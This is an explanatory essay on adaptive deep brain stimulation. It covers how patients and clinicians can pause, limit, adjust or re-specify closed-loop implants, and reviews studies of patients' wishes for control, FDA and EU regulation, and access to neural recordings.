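If a patient feels worse on adaptive stimulation, there are several ways to intervene without waiting for a better control signal or reward function. Someone can stop the stimulation, or at least its automatic changes; limit what the device can do while it keeps running; adjust the current strength of the treatment; or re-specify the signal, thresholds or rule, which also changes the objective. Patients can usually stop the device and sometimes adjust it, but they depend on a clinic or manufacturer to limit or re-specify it.

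| | Medtronic's adaptive mode | RNS System | UCSF's experimental gait controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Patient can pause adaptation or turn stimulation off | Patient can hold a magnet over the implant | Team can return the patient to the usual settings |
| Limit | Clinic sets the lowest and highest current | Clinic sets the charge and the daily maximum | Team sets the range, from half to all of the usual amplitude |
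| Adjust | Patient can switch programs or change the strength if the clinic allows it | Clinic only | Team |
| Re-specify | Clinic sets thresholds, Medtronic decides which signals and rules exist | Clinic sets detectors, NeuroPace decides which types exist | Team chooses the signal, threshold and timing within the study protocol |

### Pausing, switching and turning off

Patients with Medtronic's implant carry a handset and a small communicator that links it to the device. Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* describes a button that pauses adaptive therapy. The implant then delivers stimulation at fixed settings that the clinician chose in advance, until the patient presses "resume". A separate button turns stimulation off. The handbook warns against turning stimulation off without medical advice because symptoms can return, which is an emergency for some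 people. Pausing is therefore safer when the adaptation seems to be the problem.

The clinic decides what else appears on the screen. It can offer several preset programs, called groups, and let the patient raise or lower the stimulation strength. Medtronic's *DBS therapy patient programmer Model TH91 for Percept™ neurostimulators* (2023) explains that an arrow turns grey when the patient reaches the end of the permitted range, and that a "revert" button restores the clinician's settings. Stecher had no such arrows in adaptive mode. No button on the handset lets a patient change a threshold or an amplitude limit.

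Pausing replaces the control rule with a fixed setting, which may not be the treatment the patient had before. A clinic may have to change which contacts deliver stimulation so that the implant can record, as happened in Berlin. If the fixed setting uses the new contacts, pausing won't restore her old stimulation. The clinic can avoid this by storing the old settings as a separate group and telling her which group that is.

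The patient also has to notice that something is wrong and be able to work the equipment. The communicator must be charged and within a metre of the implant. This is hard for someone whose hands are shaking or who has just fallen with the handset out of reach. The FDA lists being unable to operate the patient device, with no one to help, as a reason not to implant the system. In practice, the patient's spouse may be the one who presses pause.

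The ADAPT-PD trial recorded temporary pauses at 74 visits, apparently 48 of them during set-up, when clinicians were still looking for good settings. According to the FDA, 142 stimulation-related side effects had resolved by the time of its analysis, 127 of them through reprogramming, changing modes or pausing. These figures do not show how many of the side effects patients could have resolved alone at home.

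### A magnet and a research team

NeuroPace gives people with the RNS System a magnet. Swiping it over the implant stores a recording, so patients can mark a seizure for the clinic to review later. Holding it over the implant suspends stimulation until they remove it. The magnet needs no battery or touchscreen, but it is a poor way to stop treatment overnight, and patients cannot use it to change a detector or ask for more stimulation. A home monitor uploads the recordings but does not give them access to the settings.

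The magnet is most useful when stimulation causes a sensation the patient dislikes, and much less useful for judging whether the treatment works. The woman UCSF treated for depression could not feel the bursts of stimulation, and the benefit in epilepsy seems to build up over years. A patient who suspends stimulation for an hour and feels no different has learned almost nothing about whether it helps her. In Parkinson's disease, a pause can be more informative because stiffness or tremor often changes quickly.

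Research teams have much more freedom to change the objective, and UCSF's gait team even tested a setting that reversed its own rule. *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026), an article in a pseudonymous newsletter, reports that testing caused brief side effects, which ended when the team returned patients to their clinical settings. Returning to those settings is harder to reconcile with a blinded trial at home, because a participant who protects herself by leaving the assigned setting also reduces the data for that condition. The protocol must still let her leave, and investigators should count how often this happens, since it is evidence about the treatment.

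### What the built-in safeguards do

Medtronic's adaptive mode has four safeguards that help prevent a false reading from causing a large change in current: a short pause in sensing after each change, a minimum duration for threshold crossings, the ramp and the amplitude limits. According to the FDA's summary, the clinician can set the minimum duration as high as 30 seconds in single-threshold mode and 6 minutes in dual-threshold mode, though typical settings are far shorter.

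The software accepts limits from 0 to 25.5 milliamps, so the useful protection comes from the limits the clinician chooses, not the factory maximum. In ADAPT-PD, the upper and lower limits were on average 0.8 milliamps apart in single-threshold mode and 0.9 in dual-threshold mode.

Suppose walking artefact keeps the reading falsely high while the current is at its lower limit. With those average ranges, a wait of 0.5 seconds in the fast mode and 2 seconds in the slow one, default ramps and a steady rise, the unwanted increase would be:

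| Length of the false reading | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.8 mA | 0.05 mA |
| 1 minute | 0.8 mA | 0.35 mA |
| 10 minutes | 0.8 mA | 0.9 mA |

The slow ramp protects the patient well against a brief jolt but not during a ten-minute walk. It also delays the increase when the reading is right, so if her medication has suddenly worn off, she waits two and a half minutes for the full increase.

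The safeguards that Koeglsperger and colleagues list for existing devices do not include an automatic return to the old fixed setting when the signal is lost. The stimulation current therefore falls to its lower limit if the rhythm fades, and rises to its upper limit if noise masks it.

Outside electrical signals can cause the same confusion. Medtronic tested the implant against electromagnetic interference, and the FDA accepted that the company had adequately reduced the risk. Some patients have a separate pulse generator for each side of the brain, and one generator could detect the other's pulses and respond to them as if they were brain activity. For this risk, Medtronic relies instead on the labelling, which tells clinicians not to use adaptive stimulation in anyone with more than one generator.

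### A limit does not correct the objective

Suppose a patient needs 2.8 milliamps to walk safely, and her device's current limits are 2.1 and 3.0. When she walks, her beta activity falls and the device lowers the current to 2.1, which is 0.7 too low. If her clinician raises the lower limit to 2.6, the current will never be more than 0.2 too low. She is much safer, but the device still lowers the current every time she needs more. If the clinician keeps raising the lower limit, it eventually meets the upper limit and she is back on continuous stimulation.

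This may be a good outcome for her, but it is a bad way to judge beta as a signal, because narrow limits make a useful signal and a useless one look almost the same. A clinic that reports few problems with adaptive stimulation may have chosen good signals, or it may have set limits so narrow that the signals control very little.

The limits can also be wrong. If her disease progresses and she needs 3.2 milliamps, the upper limit will cause undertreatment even if beta tracks her symptoms well. An amplitude limit also doesn't restrict how long the current stays at the minimum or maximum, so Stecher could spend weeks at a strength that suited him only during sleep. The daily cap on bursts in the UCSF depression case limited total stimulation instead, but it had its own problems.

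### When manual changes and automatic ones collide

If patients can turn the current up in adaptive mode, the controller may undo the change. More current lowers beta, and if beta falls below the lower threshold, a dual-threshold device reduces the current again.

One way around this is to let the patient move both limits together, within an outer range set by the clinic. Suppose her limits are 2.1 and 3.0 and the outer range is 1.9 to 3.2. A single press could move the limits to 2.3 and 3.2 for the afternoon. Beta would still control the current between them, but the current could no longer fall below 2.3. The arrows and revert button on the existing handset would suit this quite well, and a time limit would restore the original limits if she forgot to.

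Manual changes can also shift the thresholds before adaptive stimulation starts. The Berlin team set its first thresholds at percentiles of the beta readings logged at home. A patient's readings at her usual setting might give thresholds of 300 and 500. If she turns the current up on the first evening of recording because she is stiff, and leaves it there, every reading might fall by 150, and the thresholds would then be 150 and 350.

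The beta readings look normal, with the same spread and daily rhythm as before. But the thresholds now reflect her brain under stronger stimulation, so the controller will raise the current whenever beta exceeds 350, which was an ordinary level for her the week before. She meant only to get through one stiff evening, but her decision has become part of the controller's objective, and her clinician may not know about it.

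The clinic can prevent this by asking her to leave the settings alone during the recording, which gives cleaner data but may leave her undertreated for days. It can instead discard the hours when the stimulation current was different, but this requires a reliable record of what she changed. Medtronic's handset helps by storing the settings in use when a patient records an event such as taking a pill. However, a patient who is struggling enough to change the strength may not stop to record the change.

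The same problem comes up when a clinician later reviews the thresholds. If a patient pauses adaptation every afternoon, her afternoons look fine in the log. The clinician would learn more about those hours from a count of her pauses than from the beta readings.

### How much control patients want

People about to have DBS surgery often say they want control over the stimulator. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. They invited every patient approved for DBS at a large medical centre over about two years, and 88% agreed to take part, so the group is less self-selected than in most interview studies. At each of three interviews, the patients marked on a line from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the settings and how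 much they felt they had over their lives.

After surgery, patients wanted less control over the device (p < 0.001), although the researchers had expected them to want more. Their sense of control over their lives increased (p = 0.004). Patients who felt more in control of their lives tended to care less about controlling the device, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Neither change was related to how much the patients' movement had improved.

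The interviews give some idea of the reasons. Among the 39 people with complete recordings, these shares raised each theme:

| Wish | Before surgery | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control over the stimulator | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because many people expressed several wishes in one interview. Those who wanted control mentioned fluctuating symptoms, long journeys to the clinic and a feeling that their bodies were their own business. One said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." Those who did not want control trusted the team, were satisfied with the results or feared harming themselves.

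The decline supports only cautious conclusions, because all these patients had continuous stimulation and the only control most of them ever had was an on/off switch that doctors advised them not to use. Before surgery, several patients counted the switch as no control, but by the end of the study they said it gave them primary control. Part of the shift between themes may therefore reflect a change in how patients described the switch rather than in what they wanted.

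These patients handed control to people they knew. A patient who says "I want the doctor to do it" has not consented to a device that changes the current every few minutes without the doctor present. Someone who trusts her programmer may also trust the programmer's choice of thresholds, but Merner and colleagues did not ask about that. They followed patients for only six months, too short to see how people feel as the disease gets worse, and most participants were white men.

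A few smaller studies come closer to adaptive devices. In a 2016 study summarised by Merner and colleagues, Eran Klein and colleagues asked people who had received continuous stimulation in trials for depression or OCD what they thought of closed-loop systems. They held focus groups with eight people and longer interviews with seven. Most participants did not want sole or primary control and preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team. Gilbert and colleagues later interviewed six people with an implant for uncontrolled seizures, some of whom felt more in control with it and some less.

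These groups are too small to establish what most patients want, but they do show that no single arrangement will suit everyone and that asking patients once, before surgery, is not enough. A clinic could ask again at six months, when patients know what living with the device is like, and then lock or unlock some controls.

### The patient, the clinician or both

The best argument for patient control is that patients are present when problems occur. A wrong threshold can ruin the weeks between programming visits, and a patient who can't walk properly should not have to wait until next month's appointment to get 0.2 milliamps more. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite recent studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators by marking how they felt on a visual scale. This suggests that patients' judgements contain enough information to improve settings, at least when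 someone structures the choices for them.

Clinicians have a different advantage, which is that they have seen many patients and know that the same symptom can have opposite causes. A patient who responds to slurred speech by turning the current up, for example, may make the slurring worse and then turn the current up again. Stimulation can also affect what a patient wants, as it may have done for the woman who spent her days at the dial of her stimulator. A pause button does not protect a patient who feels wonderful and sees no reason to press it.

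A clinician can be an expert in stimulation and still not know how a particular patient does from day to day. The clinician sees her for an hour, often at her best time of day, and otherwise relies on a log of the brain signal, which may itself be misleading. The Berlin team raised one man's lower limit because of events he had logged himself, which the brain recording alone would not have revealed.

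In *Staying in the loop* (2017), Sara Goering, Klein and colleagues approach shared control through relational autonomy, the idea that people can govern their own lives while depending on others, and often do it better with the right support. On this view, a patient who leaves the programming to a team she trusts keeps her autonomy, provided the team listens to her. Merner and colleagues think their results fit this account. One of their participants described a partnership in which the programmer "knows the technology, but she doesn't know how I feel."

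The idea is attractive, but it is too vague unless it specifies who prevails when the patient and the clinic disagree. For Parkinson's disease, a reasonable division would let the patient pause adaptation at any time and adjust the limits slightly, while the clinic controls the thresholds and the outer range. Someone would also follow up on each pause to ask why. For devices that affect mood, the case for requiring a conversation is stronger before an increase than before a pause, because elation can lead a patient to ask for more stimulation. Even then, a patient should be able to refuse stimulation without first convincing anyone that her reasons are good.

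Shared control also takes staff time. Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that more than 40,000 people already had an implant on which a clinic could switch on the adaptive feature wirelessly. Many of them have other conditions, no usable signal or no need for the feature. If only 10,000 started using it, and each needed 7.8 visits, the Berlin average, clinics would need to provide 78,000 visits. NeuroNews International's *Medtronic earns US FDA approval of “world’s first” adaptive DBS system* repeats the company's view that automatic adjustment minimises the need for patients to adjust stimulation by hand. This is convenient when the thresholds are right, but it saves the clinic no time until someone has set them correctly.

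### What the FDA approved

In February 2025, the FDA approved adaptive stimulation as an additional programming option for an existing treatment. The implants already contained the software in disabled form, so Medtronic did not have to change the hardware. The agency relied on earlier evidence that DBS works for Parkinson's disease and asked for evidence about the new option, which came from ADAPT-PD and from software and interference tests. It did not convene its outside advisory panel, reasoning that the panel had already reviewed substantially the same information.

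The FDA knew about most of the trial's weaknesses and acknowledged that nobody could say which patients were likely to benefit. It still concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the risks for carefully selected patients. It counted patients' preferences in favour of approval, along with the pause button, which it describes as an important feature of the software.

This decision is defensible for an option that people can try and then abandon, but it depends heavily on clinics. Under the labelling, clinics should select patients carefully, allow enough time for set-up, see patients regularly for at least the first two months, and offer prompt unscheduled visits when something goes wrong. The FDA calls access to these unscheduled visits crucial because side effects were so common during set-up. Specialist centres in trials can usually provide them, but a patient who lives four hours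 from the nearest clinician able to program the device may have much less of this protection.

None of the trial's endpoints tested whether beta rose and fell with a patient's symptoms while the device was adapting. In effect, the FDA asked whether patients did acceptably well on the whole system, which is the most important thing to know before selling it.

The approval does not cover other controllers that use related hardware. *BCI, Decoded* notes that the approval does not establish that the experimental gait controllers work, so UCSF's step-by-step stimulation would need its own evidence.

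### Changing the algorithm later

A clinician can change a patient's thresholds without asking a regulator, because the device's approval covers the whole permitted range. The manufacturer may need a supplement to its approval to change the software. In December 2025, for example, the FDA approved updates to Medtronic's clinician programming software under a related authorisation for dystonia, ten weeks after receiving the application (FDA, 2025).

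Since 2022, a predetermined change control plan has been another route under US law. The manufacturer describes in advance what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result would be good enough. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. In an approval order for another supplement to the same Medtronic system, the FDA requires annual reports that include any changes made under such a plan. It also requires labelling that specifies the training or experience practitioners need.

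Such a plan would work well for a better artefact filter, which engineers can test on stored recordings with known errors. It is riskier for a new control signal. Suppose a company wants to replace total beta power with its periodic part, and the plan requires the new signal to predict symptom scores at least as well as the old one in recordings from 200 patients. The new signal could pass and still fail in use, because it was not controlling stimulation when the recordings were made. A sensible plan would also require a comparison while the new signal controls stimulation, and a way to go back to the old version.

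Controllers that keep learning from each patient would be much harder to oversee. Two people could leave the clinic with identical software and have different control rules a month later. The regulator would then have to approve the learning process, including the reward function and the range of actions, because there would be no finished control rule to review.

Reporting systems may also miss the failures that matter most here. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. But a stimulator that correctly follows a badly set threshold has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, and several weeks of slowness may not count as a serious injury. If the clinic changes the threshold and the patient improves, quite possibly no one will report the problem.

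### European rules and UNESCO's recommendation

Medtronic (2025) announced in January that its adaptive system could carry the CE mark in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The EU puts brain stimulators in its highest risk class for medical devices. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess them before sale, and the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical evidence afterwards.

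The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for some devices but may not apply to current ones. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions, for "explicit or implicit objectives". Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have fully defined. A dual-threshold stimulator seems to be excluded because people chose every step of its rule. A controller whose neural network learned its policy from recordings would probably count as AI, and as high-risk AI, since a notified body has to assess the implant.

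The Act requires risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Much like the American plans, the Act also allows systems to keep learning if the manufacturer specified the changes at the first assessment.

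The distinction between the two kinds of device makes some sense, because a learned policy is harder to inspect than two thresholds, but it doesn't reflect how badly a patient can fare. Stecher's weeks at the minimum current and the stuck hemispheres in Berlin both involved a simple rule. The right to stop the system would not have helped these patients much, since they could already switch out of the adaptive mode. They needed somebody to notice sooner that the thresholds or the signal were wrong.

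UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers medical implants as well as consumer products such as headbands, and calls on governments to protect mental privacy, freedom of thought and informed consent. It is not binding, but it may influence national laws, especially on neural data. It is too broad to settle what evidence a company needs before it lets beta power control someone's stimulation.

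### Who can see the recordings

Medtronic's patient handbook lists functions for checking the battery, changing programs and recording events, but none for viewing the patient's own brain signal. Clinics can access much more data. For example, the ADAPT-PD investigators exported device data, including the sensing data, as files that ordinary software can read. Patients therefore usually have to ask the clinic for their recordings.

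European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. In the United States, patients can generally get the records that a clinic uses to make decisions about their care. This right is less useful for data that nobody has downloaded, because an implant with limited memory may have overwritten the recordings from a bad week by the time the patient asks for them.

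Access would help most with simple faults. Anyone can see from a chart that the current has been at its minimum for nine days, whereas recognising a heartbeat in a beta recording takes an expert. A handset that showed the share of time at each limit would have given Stecher specific evidence to take to his clinic, or to a second one. It would also show patients when the current hardly varies, which they may want to know before agreeing to more programming visits.

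A patient should be able to see her own log when she asks for it, although there are reasons for caution. A daily log can reveal when someone sleeps and takes her medication, and a patient who watches her beta activity all day may start to worry more about the number than about how she feels. Koeglsperger and colleagues raise privacy and data ownership as unresolved problems. Colorado and California have added neural data to their consumer privacy laws, but those laws largely leave medical records to existing health rules.

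### Does any rule test the signal itself?

None of the rules above specifically requires a company to show that a brain signal keeps tracking how a patient is doing once stimulation responds to it. The FDA's guidance on automatic devices comes closest, because it distinguishes the controlled variable from the sensor's reading. A reviewer who takes this distinction seriously will ask how well the two agree, but the guidance is mainly about machines whose target a laboratory can measure.

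For a first approval, regulators can largely do without such a rule, because the signal is good enough if patients do well in a trial. If they do badly, a strong correlation will not justify approving the device. Doctors have used many effective drugs without knowing why they worked.

Trial results are a less convincing reason to trust the device after the trial ends. A patient may use it for ten years, through changes in medication, disease and software, and nobody will repeat the trial for her. If her clinicians know that beta activity tracked her slowness last year and no longer does, they have a reason to pause adaptation before she starts to fall. Otherwise, they know only that most trial participants did well, and have to wait until she complains.

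The check could be simple. For a week before each review, her phone could ask her a few times a day how well she is moving, as the Berlin team's app did, and the clinic could compare her answers with the beta and current recorded at the same times. Some answers would be noisy or missing. The clinic would also need to know when she had paused the device, and to remember that good control can weaken a correlation even when the signal is right. But if she repeatedly reported being slow while beta was low and the current was at its minimum, her clinician would have grounds to return her to continuous stimulation that day.
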